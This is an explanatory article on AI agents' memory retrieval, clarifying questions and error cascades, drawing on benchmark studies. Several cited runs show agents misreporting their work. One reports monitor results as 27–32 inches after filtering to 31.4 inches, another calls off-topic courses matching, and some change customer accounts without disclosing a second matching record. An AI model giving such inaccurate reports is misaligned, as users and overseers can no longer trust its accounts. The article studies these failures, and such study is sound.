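A clarifying question helps only if the user's answer resolves the uncertainty. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and zip code to tasks from a retail benchmark. The two newest models tested on these tasks made 14 changes to accounts after questioning whether they had the right one. Ten of these changes followed an answer that could not have identified the account, and none followed an answer that did. *π-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, likewise found clarification useful only when it targets the specific missing requirement. "What is your limit per night?" is therefore a better question than "Do you have any hotel preferences?"

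*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studied how the timing of clarifications affects long tasks with incomplete instructions. A clarification of the goal lost nearly all its value after the first 10% of the task, while a clarification of an input stayed useful until about halfway. Asking later than that led to worse results than never asking. An agent may therefore do better to look up preferences before its first action, since if it searches only as needs arise, it may discover a gap too late for a question to help.

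#### How the user wants to be asked

Some people would rather answer a question than correct a guess, while others find frequent questions irritating. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can learn such preferences. Its benchmark, MemPABench, has four simulated users based on television characters, each with 99 sessions over four months. The users have preferences about things such as how much the agent does on its own and how it asks for missing information, and these can differ between work and personal life.

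Averaged over four models, agents chose the setting that the user wanted at these rates:

| Memory | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.2% |
| No memory | 49.6% |
| Three retrieval-based systems | 49.9% to 50.0% |
| A memory file that the agent reads in full | 59.2% |

When Li and colleagues told the agents the correct setting, the agents chose it almost every time. The retrieval-based systems did poorly largely because they rarely supplied the preference. In a sample of 334 decisions, the retrieved text contained an applicable preference only seven times. In one case, a user had objected to an unprompted reminder. All three systems had stored the objection, but their searches returned other material, and the agent chose to keep contacting the user. A failed retrieval can therefore hide both a preference and how the user would like the agent to act when that preference is missing.

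Agents that used the memory file made errors too, often applying a preference from work to personal matters or the reverse. For two of the settings that govern how to request information, even agents that had chosen the correct preference mostly asked too little and relied on assumptions.

An agent can reduce the burden by asking questions whose answers will be useful again. The web agent in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026) looks for gaps in a user's profile and prepares questions about them. Its rules favor lasting preferences over passing details, exclude questions the user has already declined to answer, and forbid the agent from guessing missing values.

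### Which mistakes the user can see and undo

The four responses differ in how easily a user can catch a mistake and reverse it.

| Response | What the user sees | Can the user undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out and say so | The gap | Yes, by supplying the detail |
| Leave it out silently | A result that looks complete | Yes, if the user notices before relying on it |
| Fill in a value and flag it | The guess | Easily for a search filter, perhaps not for a purchase |
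| Fill in a value silently | What looks like the user's own preference | As above, but the user has little reason to check |
| Search again | Usually only a delay | The search changes nothing, but a misleading record can lead to a silent wrong value |
| Ask | The question | Nothing to undo, though the interruption has a cost |

A simple rule captures the trade-off between guessing and asking. If a guess has probability q of being wrong, a wrong guess costs L, and a question costs c, then asking is better on average when

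qL > c

Suppose a guess is wrong 30% of the time and a question takes a minute of the user's time. If a wrong review filter takes two minutes to notice and remove, guessing takes 0.6 minutes of the user's time on average, so the agent might as well guess and flag it. If a wrong booking takes two hours to sort out, the average rises to 36 minutes, and the agent should ask. These estimates assume that the user notices the mistake and loses no more time once it's fixed. A silent guess can waste more time, since later steps may build on it.

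Making an action reversible does not help much if the user never learns that it may need reversing. Zhao and colleagues gave 13 earlier agents a version of their tasks with an undo tool, and agents that had previously held back acted more often. But of the 12 agents that acted when the search had counted a second record, 11 told the user about that record in at most half of those runs. In the retail tasks, when a search returned the wrong customer first, earlier agents changed that customer's account in about a quarter of conversations. In most of those cases, the agent had not questioned whether it had the right account.

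## How an early miss affects the later steps of a task

In the Persona2Web request for a doctor, the user asks for one on their preferred website, which is Zocdoc. Suppose the search finds the user's usual area and preference for a female doctor but misses every Zocdoc booking, and the only medical website in its results belongs to a local hospital. A first mistake like this is called a root error, and the later mistakes it causes are called cascade errors. The table shows this invented case through to its end.

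| Step | What the agent does | Why it seems reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup | Concludes that the user prefers the hospital's website | No other medical website appears in the results |
| Navigation | Opens the hospital's list of doctors | The lookup pointed there |
| Filtering | Filters by area, finds no filter for gender and moves on | The website does not offer one |
| Choice | Picks the nearest doctor, who is a man | He is the closest match on the list |
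| Report | Tells the user it has found a doctor nearby on their preferred website | This agrees with everything the agent has concluded |

The search found the gender preference, but the agent had trouble applying it because the agent was on the wrong website. Missing one preference can therefore make it harder to apply another that the search found. The agent could still have checked each doctor's profile, so dropping the preference was partly a separate mistake.

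Parts of this pattern occurred in a real Persona2Web run about computer monitors. The user's history pointed to both eBay and Best Buy, and the agent chose Best Buy as "a reasonable starting point". The user usually looked for monitors of 27 to 32 inches. The agent applied Best Buy's filter for 26.5 to 31.4 inches, which excludes 32-inch models, but its final report described the results as 27 to 32 inches. A user reading that report would have no reason to suspect that 32-inch models were missing.

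In the Coursera run, the agent gave a confident but wrong report even though its lookups had succeeded. It found the right website, budget and course length, then recommended three "sales negotiation courses" and told the user that all three matched their preferences. One was about creating a sales pitch presentation with Copilot, and the other two were about designing a pitch deck and making a promotional video in Canva. A duration filter narrower than the user's ten-hour limit could have removed the real negotiation courses, but the published log doesn't establish the cause.

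### Looking up preferences before or during the task

With pre-execution access, the agent uses the rewritten request as its objective at every later step. If the search in the run about work-related books had missed the user's preferred format, "search Amazon for product management books" would still have looked like a complete task. Kim and colleagues note that any constraint left out at this stage stays out for the rest of the run, and that an irrelevant or outdated record does similarly lasting damage.

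With on-demand access, the agent can keep the user's own words in its objective. In the Coursera run, the objective still included "my typical budget and course length limits" after the agent had reached the website, and the planner then looked up both limits.

An agent can also write a better query after seeing the website. In the cruise run, the planner queried "activity type, activity level, price range" only after the agent had opened Carnival's excursions page. Two steps later, it applied filters for the same three attributes, so it may well have taken them from the page. An agent that makes all its queries before the first action has to guess which attributes it will need on a website.

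On-demand access helps only if the agent asks again while the answer can still change the outcome. In the sports-team run, the agent took four more actions after its lookups and never asked about the baseball team again. In the doctor example, the agent needed to ask about the website again, but the missing filter was only a weak hint that the website was wrong. Asking again which gender of doctor the user preferred would not have helped, because the agent already had that preference.

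Either scheme can do better, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a search finds a stored preference 80% of the time. If an agent with pre-execution access thinks to ask about 90% of the preferences it will need, it obtains 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of them. If an agent with on-demand access asks about 85%, it obtains 68% with one query for each preference. If later queries recover half of the preferences that the first queries missed, its total rises to about 77%.

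In results published in February 2026, Kim and colleagues compared the schemes using five models. The table gives the average of the website and preference scores, with success rates in parentheses.

| Model | AgentOccam, on-demand | AgentOccam, pre-execution | Browser-Use, on-demand | Browser-Use, pre-execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.649 (7%) | 0.619 (7%) | 0.655 (13%) | 0.671 (10%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.658 (6%) | 0.639 (7%) | 0.767 (13%) | 0.727 (13%) |
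| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.486 (2%) | 0.362 (0%) | 0.597 (2%) | 0.659 (3%) |
| Qwen3-80B-Instruct | 0.550 (7%) | 0.675 (5%) | 0.674 (3%) | 0.720 (3%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.587 (1%) | 0.622 (0%) | 0.612 (1%) | 0.680 (2%) |

GPT-4.1 scored higher with on-demand access on both agents, while Qwen3 and Llama scored higher with pre-execution access. For o3 and Gemini, the better scheme depended on the agent. Kim and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1 is better at identifying what is needed during a task, and that Qwen3 and Llama are better at planning ahead.

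That explanation is possible, but the differences are small. The largest gap between schemes in the table is 0.125, and Qwen3's preference score with on-demand access differed by at least that much between two of the researchers' experiments. The success rates are too low and too close together to show whether the explanation is correct.

Preference scores were higher with pre-execution access in seven of the ten comparisons, and website scores were higher with on-demand access in six. Agents may look up the website at the start of a task under either scheme, but fail to look up smaller details once they are navigating. With only ten comparisons, this slight pattern could also be chance.

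### When a task needs several preferences

A level 2 request in Persona2Web conceals a website and two preferences. On some websites, such as Amazon and OpenTable, the agent also needs the user's location. If a task needs m preferences and the search finds each one with probability r, the simplest estimate of the chance of finding them all is

r^m

If finding one preference doesn't change the chance of finding the others, a search that finds each preference with probability r = 0.8 will find all m = 3 preferences with probability 0.8³ = 0.51, or only about half the time.

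| Chance of finding each preference | Two needed | Three needed | Four needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 51% | 41% |
| 90% | 81% | 73% | 66% |
| 95% | 90% | 86% | 81% |

To find all three preferences in 90% of tasks, the search would have to find each one about 96.5% of the time.

The assumption that misses are independent is doubtful, because the same model writes all the queries and the same program searches the same store. Suppose the search finds each preference 95% of the time for half of all users and 65% of the time for the other half. The average is still 80%, but the chance of finding all three preferences is 57%, compared with 51% when the rate is 80% for every user. If the search always found either all of a user's preferences or none, the chance would be 80%. For the same average rate, correlated misses make success more likely when a task needs every preference, but less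 likely when any one of several records would be enough.

The formula also treats all preferences as equally important. Missing the user's preferred sort order affects one click, while missing their preferred website changes which products, prices and filters the agent sees from then on. The formula covers only the lookups, so it doesn't show how often a mistake in one action leads to a mistake in the next.

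### How often one wrong step follows another

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (September 2026) studied this step by step in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. They collected 2,518 agent runs: 1,851 in a command-line terminal, which they call computer use, 565 in software engineering, and 102 in biological data analysis. The agents in the first two groups used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi-K2-Instruct, all since overtaken by newer models. The researchers had a correct or incorrect label for every step in those two groups.

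| | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Next step is wrong after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Next step is wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |

These figures are enough to build a two-state chain, a model in which the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the previous step was correct. Let w be the long-run share of wrong steps in computer use. Some wrong steps follow correct ones and the rest follow wrong ones, so

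w = 0.053(1 − w) + 0.581w

which gives w = 0.053 / 0.472, or about 11%. The actual share was close to that: 6,257 of the 57,622 computer-use steps were wrong, or 10.9%.

The chain can also be used to estimate how many runs contain no mistakes. If the first step is as likely to be correct as one that follows a correct step, a 20-step run has no mistakes with probability 0.947^20, or 34%. If every step instead had the same 11% chance of being wrong, regardless of earlier steps, only 9% of runs would have no mistakes.

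| 20-step runs | Two-state chain | Independent errors, same long-run average |
|---|---|---|
| Computer use: runs with no wrong step | 34% | 9% |
| Computer use: wrong steps in the other runs | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| Software engineering: runs with no wrong step | 54% | 37% |
| Software engineering: wrong steps in the other runs | 2.0 | 1.5 |

When errors cluster, more runs have none, and the runs that do go wrong have more of them. The average error rate therefore describes few individual runs well. Many tasks have no errors and some have long series of them, though a developer who sees that 11% of steps are wrong might expect a few small mistakes in every task.

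### Whether one error causes the next

The jump from 5.3% to 58.1% does not prove that one wrong step causes another, because hard tasks would also produce clusters of wrong steps. Suppose an agent gets 60% of steps wrong on one task in six and 1% wrong on all the others, and that no mistake affects any later step. A wrong step would then be a strong sign that the task is one of the hard ones, so the step after it would be wrong 55% of the time, compared with 5.4% for the step after a correct one. These rates are close to those in the computer-use runs.

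The two explanations predict different numbers of runs with no wrong step. Of the 1,851 computer-use runs, 1,022 (55%) had none, although some of these still failed. For runs of 31 steps, the average length, the two-state chain predicts that 18% would have no wrong step, and the example with easy and hard tasks predicts 61%. Real runs vary in length, so the comparison is rough, but the chain would predict 55% only if runs had about 11 steps. Differences between tasks therefore probably explain much of the clustering.

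Differences in difficulty between tasks may not explain the whole pattern. If they were the only cause, mistakes would be equally common at the start and end of a run. Rahman and colleagues found that in failed runs, each third contained more mistakes than the one before. They also had a model sort the mistakes into root errors and cascade errors, which result from earlier mistakes. The share of root errors fell from 58% in the first third to 46% in the middle and 39% in the last. This fits the idea that errors spread, but it depends on a model's judgment of what caused each mistake, and a second model agreed with that judgment only moderately well. The later parts of a task may also be harder in themselves.

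Song and Cai (2027), in *World Model Science*, had the same difficulty with customer-service tasks from a retail benchmark. Errors clustered more than independent errors with the same average would, and a two-state chain captured more of the pattern. They then tested whether early signs of strain in a run, which they call stress, predicted later errors. The prediction scored 0.616 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Task difficulty predicted the errors about as well, and combining the two improved the prediction only slightly.

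When Song and Cai raised the stress in a controlled puzzle, stress predicted collapse almost perfectly (0.979), so added pressure can make an agent fail. In ordinary runs, however, the effect of early trouble is hard to separate from the effect of a hard task.

Rerunning the task in the oracle condition avoids this problem for a missed record, because the task is equally hard with and without the record.

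### Recovery and silent failure

Of the roughly 1,120 runs in which annotators identified a first mistake, 69.5% ended in failure. Rahman and colleagues count a run as recovered if the agent completes the task, even if it never acknowledges the mistake. In 38.5% of the runs, the agent's reasoning contained no sign that it had noticed the mistake. In 72.6%, the agent carried on without correcting it. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught their own mistake in only about one run in seven. Rahman and colleagues describe the findings on recovery and noticing as directional because they come from smaller samples than the rest of the study.

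Recovery varied greatly between domains:

| | Agent did not notice the first mistake | Agent completed the task anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 76% | 72% |
| Computer use | Less than half | 19% |

Within each domain, noticing a mistake changed an agent's recovery rate by no more than two percentage points. Rahman and colleagues attribute the gap between domains to feedback. In software engineering, tests expose errors and confirm repairs, so an agent can fix a problem without understanding where it began. Terminal tasks provide less of this feedback. The domains also differ in other ways, including task difficulty, so feedback may not fully explain the gap.

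If feedback does matter this much, an agent that has missed a preference is at a disadvantage, because the websites it uses have no information about what the user usually chooses and so can't return an error when the agent gets it wrong. A shopping website will show results for the wrong budget, and an airline will sell a window seat to someone who always sits on the aisle.

Most of the failures were also silent. In about 84% of failed runs in software engineering and computer use, the final step looked correct on its own. That figure includes the roughly 43% of failed runs that had no identifiable first mistake, in which every step was correct by the researchers' definition. Among failed runs that did contain a mistake, roughly 70% ended on a correct-looking step.

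Song and Cai measured a similar mismatch on GAIA, a benchmark of research questions for general assistants. They compared the validity of each action with the accuracy of the agent's beliefs about the overall task. The gap was widest, at 0.857 out of a possible 1, when agents drew intermediate conclusions. An agent can thus take a series of valid actions while holding mistaken beliefs about the task. In a simulated household, however, agents quickly abandoned mistaken beliefs, although they often abandoned correct ones too.

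#### Would a missed record count as a mistake?

The labels limit how far these figures apply to a lookup of a user's history. Rahman and colleagues count a step as wrong only if it meets three conditions:

- the agent commits to a decision, as opposed to merely reading something
- the decision is wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time
- the decision leads away from any path that could still complete the task

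Searching the memory store is a form of reading, so a retrieval miss would probably not count as the first mistake. In the doctor example, choosing the hospital's website would probably not count either, since the agent had no evidence of Zocdoc. The first mistake might be dropping the gender preference, or there might be none. A run like this could easily be among the 43% of failures with no identifiable first mistake.

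A false absence report is different. In the sports-team run, the agent's search results could not support its conclusion that the user had no baseball team, so an annotator could reasonably mark that step as wrong.

The study also contains little direct evidence about memory. Its list of 88 kinds of mistake includes retrieval failure, in which the agent does not retrieve relevant information in its context, but none of the 6,967 classified mistakes fell into that category. The category for guessing at an ambiguous instruction when the agent should have asked was also empty. Terminal and coding tasks usually state what they require, so agents have few chances to make the errors that matter most in a personalized task.

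### Where the simple model breaks

The formula r^m also models longer tasks. If an agent completes each of m parts with probability r, independently of the others, it completes the whole task with probability r^m. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (April 2026), Wang, Bai and colleagues tested how success changes as tasks get longer, using more than 3,100 runs by agents based on GPT-5-mini and Claude-4-Sonnet. For web tasks, they combined several short tasks into one request, such as adding laundry detergent to a wish list and then finding the total of a cancelled order.

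Success rates held up at first as parts were added to a task, then dropped sharply. The drop came after only a few additions in web tasks and later in operating-system and database tasks. In simulated robot-arm tasks, which have the most detailed published figures, the GPT-5 agents' success rate fell from 92.6% to 40.7%, 25.9% and 7.4% as the tasks grew longer. Even if the number of parts had doubled each time, the rate would have fallen only to 86%, 74% and 54% with each part succeeding or failing independently.

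Longer tasks therefore seem to make the individual parts harder. In the detergent example, the agent added the product to the wish list and found the order total, $365.42, but then concluded that it still had to add a detergent and began searching again. In another example from Wang and colleagues, an agent filtered for new products as instructed and later put a renewed one in the cart. An agent could likewise retrieve a preference correctly at the start of a long shopping task and later fail to apply it.

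Part of the drop on web tasks may come from how Wang and colleagues chose the tasks. They started with ones that GPT-5-mini had solved in a baseline run, and some of those successes were probably lucky. An agent that solves a task 80% of the time will often solve it in a single baseline run, but it will complete three such tasks in a row only about half the time.

These results do not contradict the two-state chain, in which more runs finish without errors when errors cluster. That is true when the average error rate stays the same, but adding parts to a task can raise it.

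*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a review of 1,547 papers on long tasks, calls the assumption that errors are independent "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". In some of the studies it cites, coding agents showed measurable warning signs before they failed, or failed mostly at one stage of the task. Neither would happen if every step carried the same independent risk of failure.

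The clearest example Chen and colleagues give is Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a very long time. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model went badly off course in some runs and rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear connection to how full the model's context window was, so running out of room does not seem to explain them. Chen and colleagues conclude that long tasks tend either to go well or to derail completely, and that researchers cannot yet reliably predict what triggers a derailment.

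## How a mistake carries over to later sessions

A retrieval miss leaves the memory store unchanged. If an agent fails to find a user's baseball team on Monday, the records that mention the Orioles are still there on Tuesday, and a differently worded query may return them. The mistake carries over to later sessions only if it changes what goes into the store.

Many agents do add to their own memory. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks*, describe the process as a loop. The agent reads from memory, acts on the task, and then updates the memory with what happened. The next session has no direct access to the earlier pages and reasoning, so it depends on what the update saved. Let M_i be the store after session i, s_i the task in that session, and T_i the transcript. Then

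m_i = Retrieve(M_(i−1), s_i)

M_i = Update(M_(i−1), T_i)

A bad retrieval can influence later ones. The agent acts on the retrieved material m_i, so m_i shapes the transcript, and the transcript shapes the store that session i + 1 will search.

### From a failed search to a stored fact

The sports-team run can illustrate this, with an invented continuation. Suppose the agent ends that session by saving the summary "User has no preferred MLB team". A week later the user asks when their team plays next, and the agent searches the store for "user preferred MLB team". A simple keyword search that gives every word equal weight would score the stored texts like this:

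| Stored text | Words shared with the query | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| "User has no preferred MLB team" | 4 | 0.82 |
| "Searched for Baltimore Orioles tickets" | 0 | 0 |

An embedding search would narrow the gap because it can connect the Orioles with baseball. The summary would probably still rank higher, since its wording is almost the same as the query's. The agent can also take an answer directly from the summary, but it has to infer a favorite team from the ticket searches. The summary no longer includes how few of the records the agent had seen.

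If the agent accepts the summary and saves the same conclusion again, the store will contain two such notes. More repetitions could push the ticket searches below the top-k cut-off. An agent that treated each note as separate evidence would also grow more confident without learning anything new.

An agent's actions can also add a mistake to the user's history. Suppose an agent misses a user's preference for hardcovers and buys a paperback. Persona2Web's records have no field for who made a purchase, and in records like these the paperback would look like the user's own choice.

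A published run by He and colleagues is similar to the invented case. They gave an agent a chain of questions leading to the designer of a solo album's cover. The agent's memory contained a note that the designer "cannot be identified precisely", and it finally answered that the name could not be determined. The note may not have caused that answer, because the agent also searched again and found no reliable source. The note also concerned a fact on the web, not a user's preference.

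Wrong positive conclusions can persist in the same way. Another chain began by asking for someone whose bachelor's degree came from a different university than their postgraduate degrees. The agent chose Barack Obama, although the clue fits a great many people. Later clues described the second author of a recent paper whose fourth author had won an award related to geobiology. The agent still gave Barack Obama as its final answer, with a stated confidence of 95%.

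### Tasks that depend on earlier sessions

Both runs come from MemoryArena, the benchmark that He and colleagues published in February 2026. It has 701 tasks, each divided into linked subtasks that the agent handles in separate sessions:

- In 150 shopping tasks, the agent buys six products that have to be compatible.
- In 270 travel tasks, it plans a group trip in which travelers refer to one another's plans.
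- In 221 web search tasks, each question adds a condition to the ones before it.
- In 60 math and physics tasks, later proofs use earlier results.

The agents carried information between sessions in three ways. Some had the whole history in their prompt, some used a memory system that condenses or reorganizes it, and some searched saved text. The table shows the share of tasks that GPT-5-mini completed in full.

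| Memory | Shopping | Travel | Web search | Math | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the prompt | 1% | 0% | 6% | 21% | 50% |
| Five memory systems (average) | 0% | 0% | 15% | 16% | 33% |
| Four retrieval systems (average) | 0% | 0% | 19% | 23% | 48% |

The near-zero results partly reflect a strict standard. Given the whole history, GPT-5-mini made 58% of the shopping purchases correctly but rarely got all six right. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which He and colleagues tested later, met 89% of the travel constraints on average but produced no fully correct group plan.

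Some failures began with a retrieval miss. In one shopping task, the agent had bought a compact soundbar and then needed a television mount. Under the task's instructions, compact soundbars go with articulating mounts, not low-profile ones. A BM25 search returned those rules but not the record of the soundbar. The agent acknowledged in its reasoning that it did not know which soundbar it had bought, but it bought a low-profile mount anyway. The same model bought an articulating mount when it had the whole history in its prompt.

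In a travel task, the first traveler was flying from St. Petersburg in March 2022, but a memory system failed to return the dates and departure city. The agent replaced the missing details with plausible defaults, as agents often do within a single session, and searched for flights from New York in March 2026.

Agents with every kind of memory succeeded less often as they moved deeper into a task. In web search, success fell fastest for agents whose prompts held the whole history and could grow too long for the model to use well. When a task required exact earlier details, such as a time slot or an intermediate result, success fell more slowly for agents that searched the saved text than for those whose memory systems condensed it.

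Either inherited mistakes or the growing difficulty of the task could explain this decline. He and colleagues looked at travel constraints that depended on other travelers' plans, counting only cases in which the earlier constraints had been met. The pass rate still fell from 48% for constraints with the shortest dependency to 15% for the longest. These agents had the whole history in view, so neither a retrieval miss nor an earlier mistake in the chain can explain the drop.

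### Feeding agents the correct earlier outcomes

A peer reviewer asked whether early mistakes were spoiling later subtasks, which would make the benchmark a poor measure of memory. In response, He et al. put the correct outcomes of earlier subtasks into the agents' memory. On a scale from 0 to 1, no score rose by more than 0.01 in shopping, web search or math, and the travel scores did not change. The result was similar whether the agents used the whole history, a memory system called Mirix or BM25.

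He and colleagues concluded that cascading errors alone do not explain the poor performance. According to the April 2026 decision to accept the paper, the test ruled out cascading as the primary cause of failure. That reading is fair for these tasks and agents, but the test had limited power to detect cascading in two of the four settings. In shopping, an agent could choose several more products correctly and still fail the task. In web search, the last prompt repeats the whole original question, so an agent can start again even if its earlier answers were wrong.

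Math is a better test because the final result builds on earlier ones, and the gain there was at most 0.008. He and colleagues then gave agents the correct outcomes together with short summaries of how to reach them. The math score rose by 0.16, from 0.26, while the shopping score rose by 0.016 and the travel score by 0.05. The gain for web search is uncertain because it is 0.54 in the review discussion but 0.05 in the published paper. The math result suggests that using a long record of earlier work gave the agents more trouble than the mistakes in it did.

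This does not mean that inherited mistakes are harmless in general. Let a be the chance that an agent succeeds when everything it inherits is correct, and e the chance that an inherited mistake spoils a task it would otherwise have completed. The success rate is then a(1 − e), and removing all inherited mistakes raises it by

ae

Suppose e is 0.5. If a is 0.02, removing the inherited mistakes adds only one percentage point, because the agent makes so many new ones. If a is 0.9, it adds 45 points. For the MemoryArena agents, a was near the low end in shopping and travel. It can be nearer the high end in tasks that depend on a single preference. On AdaptArena, for example, Gemini-3-Pro completed 83% of tasks when it had the correct preference.

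### One planted error in a running total

*Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, June 2026) tested an agent that sees one purchase at a time and must give the total so far. Kwon planted a wrong subtotal at the first purchase. After each step, a program compressed the interaction into a memory of at most 200 characters, and the next step received only that memory. In the condition Kwon calls lossy, the memory kept the conclusion but dropped the quantities and prices behind it. At the end, Kwon told the agent which subtotal was wrong, without giving the right value, and asked for the correct total.

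| Purchases in the chain | Wrong totals, Llama-3.1-8B | Wrong totals, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Final total corrected, Llama | Final total corrected, Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 12% | 19% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 17% | 12% |
| 4 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 8% | 0% |
| 8 | 7.3 | 7.0 | 0% | 0% |

Without the planted error, neither model gave a wrong total at any length. The planted error therefore accounts for all the mistakes here, since passing information through memory did not cause any on its own.

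Most of the rise from 0.7 to 7.3 wrong totals is due to chain length, because the longer chains have more totals that could be wrong. The share of Llama's totals that were wrong rose from about 70% to 91%. The error mostly persisted through nearly the whole chain rather than accelerating.

When the memory kept the purchases instead of the total, both models corrected every one-purchase chain. They corrected none of the eight-purchase chains, because 200 characters could not hold all the purchases.

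A running total is an extreme case because every step depends on the one before. Most preferences don't depend on each other in this way. A false note about a user's baseball team would affect requests about baseball and perhaps tickets or gifts, but not which hotel the agent books. A false note about where the user lives could spoil far more tasks.

### How long a stored error lasts

In *When Errors Become Memories* (August 2026), Xiao, Wang and colleagues planted one false statement in the assistant's third reply in each simulated conversation and traced it over the next 12 turns. The false statements were about things like the user's preferences, plans and routines. The answering models were small (Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo3-7B), and each exchange was a turn in one conversation, not a separate session.

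The error soon faded from ordinary replies. Xiao and colleagues found that planting it raised the share of replies containing it by 58 percentage points for Qwen and 64 for OLMo one turn later. By the twelfth turn, the increase had fallen to 4 points for Qwen and 7 for OLMo.

The error lasted longer in memory than in replies, and the assistant could still repeat it when asked directly, even after it had stopped appearing otherwise. An assistant may therefore seem to have recovered when the conversation has only changed subject. In the baseball example, the user could make months of requests about travel and shopping without seeing any sign of the false note.

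How long the error stayed in memory depended on how the system stored it. One system rewrote its memory after every turn, and the error gradually disappeared. Another kept each exchange as a separate entry and returned the three best matches, and the error remained throughout. A browsing history made of separate records resembles the second design, although a false entry can do harm only in a session where a search returns it. Rewriting is not clearly better, because it can also gradually erase correct details.

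Preference errors lasted longest in Qwen, while errors about plans lasted longest in OLMo. Xiao and colleagues also separated the effect of an error entering memory from the effect of it changing what the user asked next. The memory route had a longer-lasting effect, and restoring the memory removed more of the remaining error than restoring the dialogue did.

These figures don't show how often an agent's own mistakes enter memory. Xiao and colleagues planted the errors and kept only the conversations in which the memory system stored them, 125 of 144 for Qwen and 120 of 144 for OLMo.

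### Missing records and false records

In October 2026, Peng, Feng and colleagues compared the two problems directly in *StateWise*. They first searched 100 real coding-agent sessions for signs of them. With a model's help, they identified 40 candidate cases in which an agent kept relying on old information despite evidence that it no longer applied, and a failure, a user correction or an unsafe change followed.

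They then built 150 coding tasks that each depended on one stored record, such as whether a branch of a software project is protected. An agent that wrongly believes a branch is unprotected may overwrite other people's work on it. GPT-5.6-sol attempted every task with the correct record, with a false version, and with the record removed. In a separate test, agents worked through 32 sequences of four tasks, with only the memory carried over from one task to the next. The last column covers the second to fourth tasks in each sequence.

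| State of the record | Correct and safe outcome | Completed, when action was required | Unsafe action | Later tasks correct and safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7% | 76.8% | 0% | 91.7% |
| False | 38.7% | 27.2% | 42.7% | 1.0% |
| **Removed** | **45.3%** | **35.2%** | **9.3%** | **0.0%** |

Removing the record lowered the rate of correct outcomes by 35 percentage points, compared with 42 for falsifying it. A missing record therefore hurt task completion nearly as much as a false one, and in the longer sequences the agent almost never succeeded with either.

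About 64 of the 92 failures with a false record included an unsafe action, compared with about 14 of the 82 failures with the record removed. A false record gave the agent a specific reason to do the wrong thing, whereas an agent that failed without the record usually caused no damage.

The removed condition is the closest of the three to a retrieval miss, because the agent plans without information it needs. But in a real miss the record is still in the store, and a later session may find it. The 0% for later tasks is therefore too low for an agent whose searches sometimes succeed, though more realistic for one that misses the same record every time.

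#### When an empty memory is safer

Kwon's experiments help explain when a false record does more harm. One arithmetic test compared an empty memory with one that contained a wrong total, such as $55, but not the prices behind it. The models could not work out the right answer from either, so the test checked whether they would report that they couldn't.

| Model | Wrong answer, wrong total in memory | Wrong answer, empty memory | Repeated the stored total when a number was required |
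|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 0% | 49% |
| Grok 4.3 | 57% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 85% |

Kwon tested eight models with either a wrong total stored in memory or an empty memory. Four did worse with the wrong total, and none did better. The other four, from OpenAI and Anthropic, declined to answer with either memory when they could reply in free text, but they mostly stopped declining when the output format required a number. Forced guesses made with an empty memory were also wrong, but they never matched the stored wrong total.

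A booking website may also require the agent to enter a date or choose a seat before it can continue. An agent that would have told the user it was unsure may instead enter whatever value its memory contains. In a test with restaurant, hotel and train bookings, Opus marked doubtful times as "unverified" but still gave the wrong time in its answer line in 49% of cases. A program that reads only that line would pass on the time without the warning.

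The advantage of an empty memory depends on the agent stopping when it has no record. On the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, some weaker models made wrong changes to orders even with no memory of the case. The smallest, Llama-3.2-3B, did so 92% of the time. The agents that Lin and colleagues tested would get only part of the benefit, since they acted in about half of the runs in which a necessary record was unavailable.

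#### Where a false absence report fits

The false records in these experiments contained a specific wrong value. A saved note that the user has no preferred team is also false, but it doesn't name a team, so it is unlikely to make an agent buy tickets for a particular wrong club. Its immediate effects may be closer to those of a removed record.

Over several sessions, the note could do more damage than a missing record. An agent that finds nothing has some reason to search again or ask the user, but it has less reason to do either if it finds a clear statement that there is no preference. That statement may stay in the store for as long as any other entry. A note such as "a search of 20 records on May 3 found no baseball team" would be less harmful, because it is true and gives the agent a reason to keep looking in the next session.

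## Checking a retrieval before acting on it

A false report of absence is easiest to correct right after the search, before the agent has acted on it or saved it to memory. The agent can run five checks at that point.

| Check | What it adds | Cost and delay |
|---|---|---|
| Did the search run? | Separates an empty result from a lookup error, such as a timeout | Almost none, if the store returns a status |
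| Do the results answer the question? | Catches a record that the search returned and the generator overlooked | One model call |
| Would other wording or a keyword search find more? | Catches some retrieval misses | Under a second for a plain search, up to about three minutes for an agent that reads through stored files |
| Does the store cover the subject at all? | Shows whether an empty result is surprising | One quick comparison, if the store keeps a list of its subjects |
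| Is it time to ask the user? | Can settle the matter even when nothing is stored | Interrupts the user, and the task waits for a reply |

In the sports-team run, the search for a baseball team probably ran normally, since the generator described the records it received. If the store had timed out, the agent should have sent the same query again.

The generator looked only for an explicit mention of a team, when it should also have looked for indirect evidence, such as the user's searches for tickets. If the generator still found nothing, the agent could have run a keyword search for the names of all 30 Major League Baseball teams, which would have matched the records that mention the Baltimore Orioles. That search might also have returned records about the football teams called the Giants and the Cardinals, which a model would have had to filter out.

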